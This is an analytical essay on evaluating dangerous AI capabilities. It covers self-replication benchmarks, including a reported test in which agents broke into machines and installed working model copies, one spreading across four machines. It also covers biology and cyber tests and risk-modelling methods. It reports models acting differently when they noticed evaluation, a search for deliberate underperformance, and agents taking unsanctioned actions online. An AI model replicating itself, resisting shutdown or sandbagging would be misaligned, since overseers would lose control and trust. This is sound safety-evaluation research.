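Earning money and surviving shutdown also depend on people and institutions outside the model. AISI simulates some of them, for example with artificial people whom the agent asks for money, so the agent's score depends on how cautious the designers made them. If real banks tightened their checks or governments searched harder for rogue agents, a model would become less dangerous without any change in its abilities.

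Replication is also only part of a harm pathway, so an assessor estimating the danger has to consider what the copies would do next. AISI says that the consequences could range from something like a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. *The Closing Window* similarly says that some systems might spread widely while being far from capable of large-scale harm.

### From under 5% to over 60%

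AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11. These evaluations cover all four capabilities but leave out nine task families, so the result isn't a score for the whole tree.

A model's average score across the steps needed for self-replication is not its chance of replicating. Suppose a model averages 60% across four necessary steps. If it scores 60% on each and the steps are independent, it will complete all four about 13% of the time. If it scores 100%, 80%, 60% and 0%, it will never complete all four.

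The five leading models scored best on the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to deploy copies and keep access to them. AISI judged that a system was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because it would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected, and the tests were simplified versions of those actions.

A model could also look less capable than it is by deliberately underperforming. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of this and found no model openly reasoning about doing badly on purpose. A few models did notice they were being evaluated and acted differently. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

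Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) said that loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities over long periods in the real world, which systems at the time could not do.

### An end-to-end test in 2026

Three months later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported a test that combined several steps. They gave an agent a single set of instructions to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there. An attempt succeeded if the copy could answer requests. The next table gives the results for five models, excluding runs in which the model refused.

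| Model | Gained full control of the machine | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

All three Claude models almost always succeeded at the break-in, so testing that step alone would have shown no progress from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. The improvement was in the copying, which had been difficult for AISI's models. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never installed a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of the 36 runs it did not refuse. Counting the 46 runs it refused, its success rate was about 15%.

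Air and colleagues had the Claude and GPT models install a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because outsiders don't have the Claude or GPT weights. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from its first machine to three others one after another in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the initial instructions. This was a single completed chain, so it doesn't give a success rate.

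The test was easy in other respects. Each target had one simple flaw, no defensive layers, and the expensive hardware needed to run a model, and the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think finding suitable vulnerable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but their test didn't require the agent to do this, earn money, or resist attempts to shut it down.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from another research group, adds a replication scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of an agent's services to reclaim resources. This is closer to METR's concern than a test on an undisturbed machine, though a routine process is a much weaker threat to the agent than a security team looking for it.

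While the scores were rising, two developers reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model. Anthropic first made it a checkpoint rather than an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, then dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026.

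### Building a tree without incidents

MITRE and Google DeepMind's team drew on real cyberattacks, so they could check their breakdowns against what attackers did. AISI had no comparable records of AI self-replication to show which steps stop most attempts, or whether real agents would take a route missing from its tree. Self-spreading computer worms are a partial precedent, but a capable AI model needs far more storage and computing power than a worm, which can be a small program that runs on almost any machine.

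Analysts can also disagree about how to make the first division of self-replication. METR's 2023 definition has three parts, and AISI's tree has four. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides replication into two parts, exfiltration and adaptation. Without incidents, it is hard to show that one division is better than the others.

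Uuk and colleagues compared two studies of replication, RepliBench and the experiment by Pan, Dai and colleagues, and rated the evidence "Speculative", their lowest category. Three reviewers judged both studies reasonable on whether they measured replication, but called for caution about how fully they covered it and whether the results would hold elsewhere. One study counted as evidence for the capability and the other against it, so under the rating rules they cancelled out.

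The conflict may be smaller than it looks. According to Air and colleagues, the earlier experiment gave the agent direct access to the target machine, and an open-weight model then copied itself 70% of the time. AISI tested whether models had the other abilities replication requires. A model could easily do well in the first test and badly in the second. The review also covers only studies found by August 2025, so its October 2026 rating doesn't account for the end-to-end test.

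AISI defends its tree with a limited claim: "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It adds that this holds only under the model of replication it is considering, and that success on every task wouldn't guarantee end-to-end success. This defence is reasonable and suits developers who want to argue that a model can't replicate, but it works only for steps that the agent can't avoid.

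An agent could work around some of the weaknesses that AISI found in 2025. One that fails an identity check might have a human accomplice, as AISI acknowledges, and the agents in the 2026 test took over a machine instead of renting one. Being unable to obtain the weights matters only while they are secret. Persistence is harder to replace, because an agent that loses all its copies has failed regardless of how it made them. A model that reliably failed at persistence would therefore give a developer a stronger argument than one that failed an identity check.

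Persistence is also one of the hardest steps to test realistically. An assessor would have to let an AI system operate on the open internet while people tried to shut it down, which could cause the harm the test was meant to help prevent. Uuk and colleagues say that responsible researchers may never be able to get highly realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities, and that this doesn't mean the abilities are absent. Incidents may provide some of the missing evidence. AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 says that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online.

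## Dividing tests by stage or by skill

METR and AISI disagree about how many parts self-replication has, but both divide it by the tasks the system must complete. The stage models for cyberattacks and biological weapons do the same. An assessor can also divide a pathway by the abilities it requires. To install a copy of itself on a new machine, a system has to recall how such machines are set up, plan the installation, and diagnose the problem if the copy doesn't start. It would need the same abilities to rent the machine or keep the copy running.

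A *stage test* asks whether a model can do what one phase of a pathway requires. A *skill test* asks whether it has an ability that many phases use, such as recall, planning, troubleshooting or reading experimental results. The two divisions cross each other. If an AI system did all the work in the office theft, they would look like this:

| Stage | Recall | Planning | Troubleshooting | Reading results |
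|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the file server | Know what software such servers run | Choose between the password and the flaw | Work out why an attempt failed | Tell what the new access allows |
| Find the file | Know how offices arrange shared folders | Decide where to look first | Recover when a search finds nothing | Recognise the current price list among old ones |
| Remove a copy | Know which ways out an office usually leaves open | Choose one of them | Work out why a transfer stopped | Check that the copy is complete |

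A stage test covers a row of this table and a skill test covers a column.

Suppose the system meets one problem at each of the three stages, has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and makes no other mistakes. It would score 50% on each stage test, and its chance of completing the theft would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. An assessor with only the stage scores would see three mediocre results and couldn't tell that they have one cause. A troubleshooting test would show her the cause and how fast the danger could grow. If the next version solves 80% of the problems, the chance of a complete theft rises to about 51%.

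A second system solves every problem in the first two stages but can never restart a stopped transfer. It scores 67% on a troubleshooting test that draws equally on the three stages, higher than the first system's 50%. Yet it never completes the theft, and the assessor will only find out why if she tests removal separately.

### Skill tests in biology

LAB-Bench (2024) tests language models on everyday tasks in biological research: finding literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, troubleshooting laboratory protocols, handling biological sequences and planning experiments. None of these skills belongs to a particular stage of an attack. Both a weapons programme and a hospital laboratory could need most of them repeatedly.

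Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that protocol troubleshooting was very difficult for models when the original benchmark came out, even with multiple-choice answers. Database questions were among the hardest, partly because models then had little access to search tools. Models have since neared the maximum score in some categories and passed the human baseline in others. *LABBench2* has more than 1,900 tasks, mostly with free-response answers and more realistic material, and models' accuracy on it is 26% to 46% lower than on the original.

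LABBench2 also shows how an assessor can isolate a skill. In one set of tasks, a model has to answer questions about a figure in a scientific paper. The assessor can provide the figure, the whole paper, or nothing, so that the model also has to find the paper. Scores fall each time she provides less. If they fall most when she takes away the paper, the model's main weakness is in searching, and getting better at reading figures wouldn't help it much.

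Even a narrow skill can consist of several separate skills. The sequence-handling tasks come in 20 types, and every model did much worse on some types than on others. Laurent and colleagues warn that the overall score can hide the specific skills a model is weak in.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is narrower than LAB-Bench and more directly related to a threat. It covers practical virology, especially troubleshooting experiments, and focuses on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses. Its developer, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, leaves out overtly hazardous material. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the 322 questions, more than any of the human experts who took the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all of them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54% for OpenAI's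 next model.

Models that anyone can download are no longer far behind, if they are behind at all. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the 107 questions without images from a revised version of the test. The best of 13 open-weight models, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. (These are different questions, so GLM-5.2 hasn't necessarily overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol.)

The scoring makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it might otherwise. Each question in the revised version lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. If a question has five statements and each is judged independently, a score of 52% corresponds to judging about 88% of statements correctly, and 21.1% to about 73%. The models' advantage is still large, but it would be misleading to call them "more than twice as accurate as experts".

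A high VCT score also doesn't mean that a novice can use the model's knowledge. Beam scored 52.0% on the revised test and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%. In the Beam trial, nine of the ten novices with a pre-launch version of Beam scored zero for their written protocols, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The VCT scores don't show why. The novices had five hours and no scientific education, so they may not have known what to ask. Beam may have refused to answer, since it turned down 64.6% of the high-risk requests in a separate test. Or writing the protocol may have required skills that troubleshooting questions don't cover.

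### Levels of cyber skill

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* (version 1.1, April 2025) sorts hacking into five main skills: reconnaissance, developing malware and other tools, using tools, operational security, and finding a way into a system. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, supplied the challenges that Google DeepMind's team grouped by skill, which probably explains why the two lists are alike.

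Irregular distinguishes a capability from a *domain*, the setting in which someone applies it. Skills therefore share the ambiguity of "reconnaissance" as a stage name. For example, finding flaws in a website is different work from finding them in the software on an office computer, so a score in one setting may not predict much about performance in the other. This weakens the main reason to test skills, that the results should carry over.

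The list leaves out programming, planning and orchestration because they aren't specific to cyber. Irregular argues that including such skills would leave no clear place to draw the line, since hackers also need English, that good cyber tests exercise them anyway, and that other assessors already measure them. The first argument is fair. But orchestration distinguished the most dangerous group in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, and Irregular also says that weak planning and orchestration often limit AI systems. An assessor who tested only the skills on the list could miss the ability that matters most.

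To turn scores into a level, Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes this method:

1. Sort the tests of one skill by difficulty.
2. Run each test several times and calculate the success rate at each difficulty.
3. Choose a success rate in advance, for example 10%.
4. Find the difficulty at which the model's success rate falls through it. This is the model's level.

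Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash illustrate the calculation, although they pool several skills. The model solved 50% of the easy challenges, 14% of the medium ones and 8% of the hard ones. Its level is therefore medium with a 10% cut-off and easy with a 20% cut-off. If it had solved two of the twelve hard challenges instead of one, it would have reached the hard level at the 10% cut-off. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information, but says that decision-makers often need one.

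Irregular then uses these levels in a threat model. It assumes that several combinations of skills make an attack possible, each with its own minimum levels, and that an AI model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. In an AND/OR tree, each combination would be a route whose leaves require a certain skill level rather than just a success. A model that can only write convincing phishing emails doesn't threaten a large company's network by itself, but one that can also exploit flaws and move between machines may.

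This is a sensible way to get from skills back to a harm, but the minimums are hard to choose, and Irregular leaves that to separate threat modelling. Someone still has to look at the stages of a particular attack to work out what level of exploitation it needs.

### Ability and willingness

A model's score on a stage test depends on both its ability and its willingness to help. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It tests 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring what hazardous-domain knowledge each model has, how well its safeguards hold when someone keeps pressing it, and how usable its answers are when it complies.

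They estimate knowledge from 3,773 multiple-choice questions with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. The chance of a correct answer is

0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The 0.25 allows for guessing among four options. If the ability equals the difficulty, the chance is 62.5%. The formula gives a model more credit for knowledge than a raw score would only in the sense that it allows for how hard the questions were, and it assumes that a single ability lies behind all the answers in a subject. Jin and colleagues therefore estimate biology and chemistry separately, and eight of the 12 models turned out to be better at biology.

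For usable answers, they report both how often the model fails to comply and how severe its answers are when it complies. Both numbers are necessary. Suppose one model complies with 10% of requests and its answers average 80 out of 100 for severity, while another complies with 40% and averages 20. The expected harm per request is 8 points for both, but a persistent attacker would prefer the first model.

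Jin and colleagues call their three measurements stages of misuse and choose not to add them up. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well their safeguards held, and models with strong safeguards didn't give less usable answers once they complied. A developer can't tell from a low stage score alone whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking it, which matters if someone might remove the safeguards.

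Leaving out the refusals doesn't solve this. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of the attempts at one ABC-Bench task, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. Counting those attempts as zero understates how much help the model gave, while discarding them limits the sample to tasks the model didn't refuse.

### The case for each division

The best reason to test by stage is that each result already corresponds to a specific part of a harm. If a model helps most with one stage, the developer knows which requests to block or watch, and other people can strengthen their defences there. A high score for a skill like troubleshooting is much harder to act on. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about releasing a weapon, but not to lose its ability to work out why an experiment failed, which is one of the main things scientists want from it.

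Skill tests adapt better to threats nobody has planned for. The Biothreat Benchmark's bacterial questions would need rewriting for viruses, whereas a test of reading results applies to both, and to attacks not yet in any tree. Skill tests are also safer to build and share. Laurent and colleagues publish their tasks, while part of the Biothreat Benchmark's framework is withheld. Outsiders can check a public benchmark for mistakes, though developers can also train models on it.

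Refusals tend to be a smaller problem in skill tests too. GPT-5.5 refused nothing on the VCT, though it refused 23% of the task mentioned above. But this pattern isn't reliable, since Claude Opus 4 refused over half of a SecureBio test about ordinary molecular biology.

Skill tests can't separate danger from usefulness. Laurent and colleagues hope their benchmark will help people build better scientific tools, so to them a rising score is good news. The same score may worry a biosecurity assessor, but she can't tell from it how worried to be. She needs at least some stage tests to make a decision about release. A skill score is more useful as an early warning that she should run the stage tests again.

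### One ability behind many scores

With both kinds of test, if one general ability drives most scores, a model that does well on one test will do well on nearly all of them. An assessor who runs a test for every stage may then be measuring the same ability repeatedly.

Factor analysis is the usual way to investigate this. The analyst gives many tests to many models, looks at how the scores correlate, and asks how few underlying abilities could account for the pattern. In a closely related method, principal component analysis, the calculation is easy if all the tests correlate equally. With k tests and a correlation of r between any two, the largest component accounts for a share of the variation equal to

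(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The share is 20% for five unrelated tests and 84% for five tests with a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, the assessor has nearly repeated one measurement five times.

The correlations between knowledge, safeguards and severity in Jin and colleagues' study range from 0.33 to 0.56. By the same reasoning, one component would account for between 55% and 70% of the variation, against 33% if the three were unrelated. But with only 12 models, even the highest correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.86. Safeguards also aren't an ability, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether abilities are correlated.

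Most of the study's knowledge questions are about basic science, and only 304 of the 3,773 concern specific hazards. The ranking of the 12 models on those 304 is almost the same as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. Apparently an assessor could learn most of the ranking from basic science questions that are no more dangerous than a university exam.

Some of that agreement is expected, because the 304 questions are part of the full set and the models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, a gap so wide that almost any test would rank them correctly. The order changes near the top, where GPT-5.5 leads on the full set and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the hazard questions, though by less than the margin of error. The finding may not hold for biology, since 265 of the 304 questions are about chemistry.

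The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares models that are much closer together. Beam's rank changed substantially from test to test, whereas each model's rank would stay roughly the same if a single ability determined their scores.

| Test | Items | Beam | Best of 13 models | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 200 | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8 |
| Rare expert knowledge | 96 | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8 |
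| Practical virology (VCT, text only) | 107 | 52.0% | 56.4% | 3 (tied) |
| Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 100 | 61.0% | 61.0% | 1 |
| ABC-Bench, first task | 10 | 82.1% | 100% | 11 |
| ABC-Bench, second task | 10 | 27.9% | 46.2% | 11 |

Some of this movement is luck. On about 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly five percentage points, and on the test where Beam ranked first, only one point separated the top five. The ABC-Bench tasks have ten items each, and on the first task, Beam and ten other models solved every item at least once in three tries. Still, Beam ranked near the top on both tests of practical virology and near the bottom on both tasks that required it to work with tools. This looks more like a difference between answering questions and carrying out a job than like chance.

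So the answer depends partly on which models are compared. Across several years of releases, general progress outweighs all other differences between models. Models from the same year differ less in general capability, so their particular strengths become visible. A developer who compares a new model with its immediate predecessor is closer to the second situation.

Developers' accounts suggest that both general and specific abilities matter. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 wasn't optimised for cyber work and that any skill it has there probably emerges from its general capabilities. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 further from GPT-5.5 for the life sciences, and it is better than GPT-5.5 at biology and comparable elsewhere. A cheap general benchmark would detect progress that comes from general capabilities but miss gains from this kind of specialised training.

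A test can be informative even when its scores correlate highly with another test's, however. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% at one stage and 20%, 10% and 0% at another. The correlation is perfect, so the second test adds nothing to the ranking, but it shows that the second stage is the obstacle and that the weakest model can't get past it. An assessor looking for a blocking set needs a model's success rate at each stage, which the correlation doesn't provide.

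Conversely, uneven scores don't prove separate abilities. All the models in the LABBench2 study scored lower on certain sequence tasks than on others, which would happen even with a single ability if those tasks demanded more of it. Evidence for separate abilities has to come from models ranking differently on different tasks.

A strong general ability would also make all the steps improve together, as in the office example, where raising the chance of success at each stage from 50% to 80% quadrupled the chance of a complete theft. An assessor who expected the steps to improve one at a time would badly underestimate how fast the danger would grow.

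### What a mixed set of tests adds

In practice, most developers divide their biological tests by both stage and skill, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports trials of how well the model could help someone acquire a weapon, along with virology tasks, knowledge questions and LAB-Bench. Based on these results, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

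The main benefit of mixing the two kinds of test is that an assessor can look for disagreements between them. GPT-5.5 was at or near the top of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but it didn't set a record on any of the three ABC-Bench tasks, which follow successive steps of one possible pathway. Reviewers who read the transcripts found strong biological reasoning and some trivial mistakes, such as wrongly indented code. An assessor who saw only the ABC-Bench scores might have concluded that the model was limited by its grasp of biology, while one who saw only the knowledge tests wouldn't have known it was limited at all.

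A low stage score is less reassuring if a user could easily fix the failure behind it. A gap in biological knowledge may take a new model to fill, whereas a user can correct an indentation error in seconds. Anthropic attributed Claude Opus 5's weakness in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and a poor sense of how much a task required. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that a smart user wouldn't let the model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour, $10,000 study, and would try better instructions or another run. This seems right if the actor in the threat model is competent enough to notice the problem. A novice might not be, so the same low score could be reassuring about a novice but not about a more competent actor.

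## How finely to divide a pathway

An assessor has to decide when to stop dividing a pathway, whether she divides it by stage or by skill. OpenAI names five stages in a biological attack, while Ackerman and colleagues list 117 tasks for bacterial attacks alone. The office theft has three steps so far, but she could split "remove a copy" into choosing a way out, preparing the file, sending it and deleting the traces, and then divide each of those again.

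Smaller steps make clearer tasks. It is easier to tell whether an attempt to "send this file past a mail filter that blocks attachments" has succeeded than an attempt to "remove a copy", which can mean several things. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the method behind SaferAI's cyber models, adds that a detailed model shows which steps drive the risk and where more research would reduce uncertainty most. Narrow steps are also easier to match with benchmarks, most of which measure narrow abilities. Updating is easier too, because if a new technology changes how attackers do one thing, Ackerman and colleagues can rewrite the affected tasks and keep the rest.

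The same SaferAI paper explains why more detail can make a model less accurate. An expert who estimates how likely a state's hackers are to get into a network can draw on everything she knows about past intrusions, including methods she wouldn't think to list. If she estimates the likelihood for particular methods instead, the total covers only those methods.

Experts may also imagine different events. Suppose two experts estimate a removal step that involves getting the file off the server and then past the guards. One pictures an email and says 0.9 and 0.2, while the other pictures a memory stick and says 0.2 and 0.9. Both put the overall chance at 0.18, but averaging their answers for each part gives 0.55 and 0.55, which multiply to 0.30. SaferAI avoids this by using only one expert's numbers in each run of its calculation. That wouldn't work for a team that gave each step to a different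 specialist.

Each division of a pathway also removes some context from the test. The assessor has to invent the situation in which the next part begins, and she often gives away part of the answer. For example, if she asks a model to get a file past a mail filter, the model no longer has to work out that email is a possible way to send the file out.

### The multiplication trap

Suppose she believes that the temp has a 0.5 chance of removing a copy, and then divides this step into five parts that must all succeed. Each part needs a chance of about 0.87, given that the earlier ones succeeded, for the product to be 0.5. If she gives each part 0.75, which may seem generous, the product is 0.24, so she has roughly halved her estimate without learning anything about the office.

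| Necessary steps | Chance each step needs for a total of 0.5 | Total if she says 0.75 for each | Total if she is 0.05 too low on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The last column is more worrying, because hardly anyone can tell a 0.95 chance from a 0.90 chance by thinking about it. An error that small matters little for one step, but it more than halves the overall probability across 14 steps. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a shared tendency to guess too low compounds with each step.

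*Multiple stage fallacy*, an article about an argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a well-known example. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%, while Silver's figures for the remaining two stages implied at most 25%. The article accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance. Silver more likely erred on the last two stages, because a candidate who had survived the first four was probably much stronger than he had assumed.

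Yudkowsky objects that people who use such chains estimate each stage's probability without considering what success at earlier stages would reveal, overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage, and favour middling probabilities. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Yudkowsky recommends never using the method.

One of his examples was a blog post estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016), who wrote the post, replied that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine a run of successes and adjust one's beliefs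 as much as one would after seeing it happen, and he considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Mathematically, the reply is correct. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and the same holds for any number of steps. Conditioning corrects the earlier example of careless and careful offices, where multiplying the temp's average chances gave 0.176 instead of 0.259. Careless offices make up about 80% of those he gets into, so once he is inside, his average chance of removing a copy is 0.74 rather than 0.5. Multiplying by 0.74 gives the correct answer.

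An assessor who tests removal on a random selection of networks measures the 0.5. To measure the 0.74, she has to test it on the networks where the model has already succeeded at the earlier steps.

Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method seems too strong. jefftk points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase, and that multiplying these shares works much better than guessing the final figure. However, a business can usually count how many people complete each step, which removes the bias towards middling numbers. Attack models mostly rely on guesses, so the criticism applies more strongly to them, though less to steps whose success rates an assessor has measured.

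Dividing a pathway into too few steps can also be misleading. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. It acknowledges that adding premises lowers the result, but warns that an argument with very few premises can make it hard to see how many things have to happen.

OR nodes can produce the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. Suppose an assessor lists ten independent ways into the server and gives each a 0.1 chance because 0.02 feels too dismissive. The chance that at least one works is then 0.65, whereas using 0.02 for each would have given 0.18.

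The way a question is framed can bias a risk estimate in either direction. In a review of Carlsmith's report, Eli complains that its framing may have led readers to underestimate the risk, because it asks how a catastrophe could come about rather than what it would take to make one very unlikely. In the office example, an assessor could list four things the temp needs to do, give each a 0.5 chance and conclude that theft is only 6% likely. If she instead listed four things the security staff need to do, the same method would give the office only a 6% chance of being safe. Trying both framings would at least show her that her estimate depends on the question she asks.

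### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues published models of nine kinds of cyberattack in December 2025, and had to choose a level of detail for them. The attackers range from state spies to amateurs who send phishing emails, with ransomware gangs and saboteurs of infrastructure in between. Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

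The team divides the chance of success most finely, but it decided against drawing a full attack tree of a typical network for three reasons:

- A single network can't represent the different effects that AI would have across a whole class of networks.
- There is little data about particular network set-ups.
- Experts might have to make an impossible number of estimates, and specifying how so many quantities depend on one another could lead to overfitting, which means treating accidents in scarce data as real patterns.

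Instead, the team uses the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time as steps that either succeed or fail. They include a tactic in a model only if failing at it would clearly ruin the attack, and the attack succeeds only if every included tactic does. An attacker who fails at reconnaissance may never launch an attack, so in several models reconnaissance has a 100% success probability and failures are counted as fewer attempts. Some models also leave out defence evasion, because the success probabilities of other tactics already reflect how well the attacker avoids detection.

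Four rules determine whether to split a tactic into techniques:

- AI relevance: split it if AI's capabilities differ between techniques in a way that tests can measure.
- Core techniques only: include a technique only if the scenario requires it.
- Support for good estimates: leave the tactic whole if nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, as is common with states.
- Potential bottleneck: leave it whole if attackers nearly always succeed at it.

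The rules deliberately make some models more detailed than others. The model of a gang may split a network break-in into several parts, while the model of a state represents it with a single number. This seems sensible, because a list of guessed techniques would make the state model look more precise without adding knowledge.

Murray and colleagues try to avoid the multiplication trap by asking experts for each tactic's chance of success given success at the tactic before it. They argue that conditioning on this one tactic is enough, which is true if nobody can succeed at a tactic without having succeeded at all the earlier ones. Even then, the expert has to remember what a series of successes implies about the target, which jefftk found hard.

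### Nine experts and a panel of language models

To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters and made a second set of estimates.

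The experts estimated AI's effect indirectly, using tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each task, the experts estimated what the quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. The team can then use these estimates to convert a new model's benchmark scores into a risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

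Each expert estimated this scenario's ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates. Each estimate required four numbers, so each expert gave 200 numbers per round. Splitting every quantity into three would have raised that to 600. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that one such model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work.

The team lacked the resources to do this for all nine scenarios, so it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. The model answered as five fictional experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

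In the models, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. These estimates use the best scores as of October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The estimated losses were significantly higher for AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increases across the scenarios. According to the summary, the tactics AI helped with most were execution, impact and initial access. The detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation.

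In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. In the espionage model, all four main quantities fell slightly, and small changes compound when multiplied. If each quantity fell by 10%, their product would fall by 34%. Compounding can also exaggerate how much AI helps attackers. If an expert who is reluctant to say "no difference" raises the chance of success at each of 14 steps by a relative 5%, the attacker's overall chance nearly doubles.

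The decreases may also be partly an artefact of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. In the distribution SaferAI uses for quantities such as damage, the mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. For a range from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, the mean is 23.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the expected damage falls to 10.

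Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the small-company scenario. For probabilities, the simulated answers were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, they were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes over ten times as high as the simulated ones. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70% too low would make the total 97% too low. The human experts also disagreed far more about these quantities than about probabilities. More detailed attack steps would do little to reduce this uncertainty, because most of it concerns how many people would attack and how much damage they would do.

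The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage and considers the models more useful for comparisons. Even comparisons need care, because the narrowing of ranges affects some scenarios much more than others.

Murray and colleagues also acknowledge many simplifications. Their model assumes that a tactic either succeeds or fails, with no partial success such as mapping half a network. It also assumes that defenders don't respond to the new threat and that attackers have full access to the AI system without safeguards. The number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Some steps have no suitable benchmark. For example, neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to manipulate people, which is central to phishing.

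The coarse division makes some estimates harder. An attacker may need lateral movement several times, but the expert gives one probability for all of it. If he needs it three times, with a 0.8 chance of success the first time and 0.9 after that because he can reuse his method, the right answer is about 0.65. The expert has to estimate the number of moves and do something like this calculation in her head. The models also leave out a leak term, which is an allowance for routes the analyst hasn't listed. This matters more as a model is divided further, because each new list of techniques may miss one.

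### Many questions, too little structure

A test can contain thousands of small questions and still have too little structure, a criticism Ackerman and colleagues make of earlier biological benchmarks. In their example, a model fails 75% of a benchmark's questions on tacit knowledge, but the 25% it gets right together provide fairly complete instructions for one task in a weapons programme, so its overall score understates the danger.

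Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, ten for each of 20 tasks. One model correctly answers all the questions for five tasks and none of the others. A second correctly answers two or three questions for every task. Both score 25%, but only the first could guide somebody through a whole task. An assessor who groups the questions by task would see the difference.

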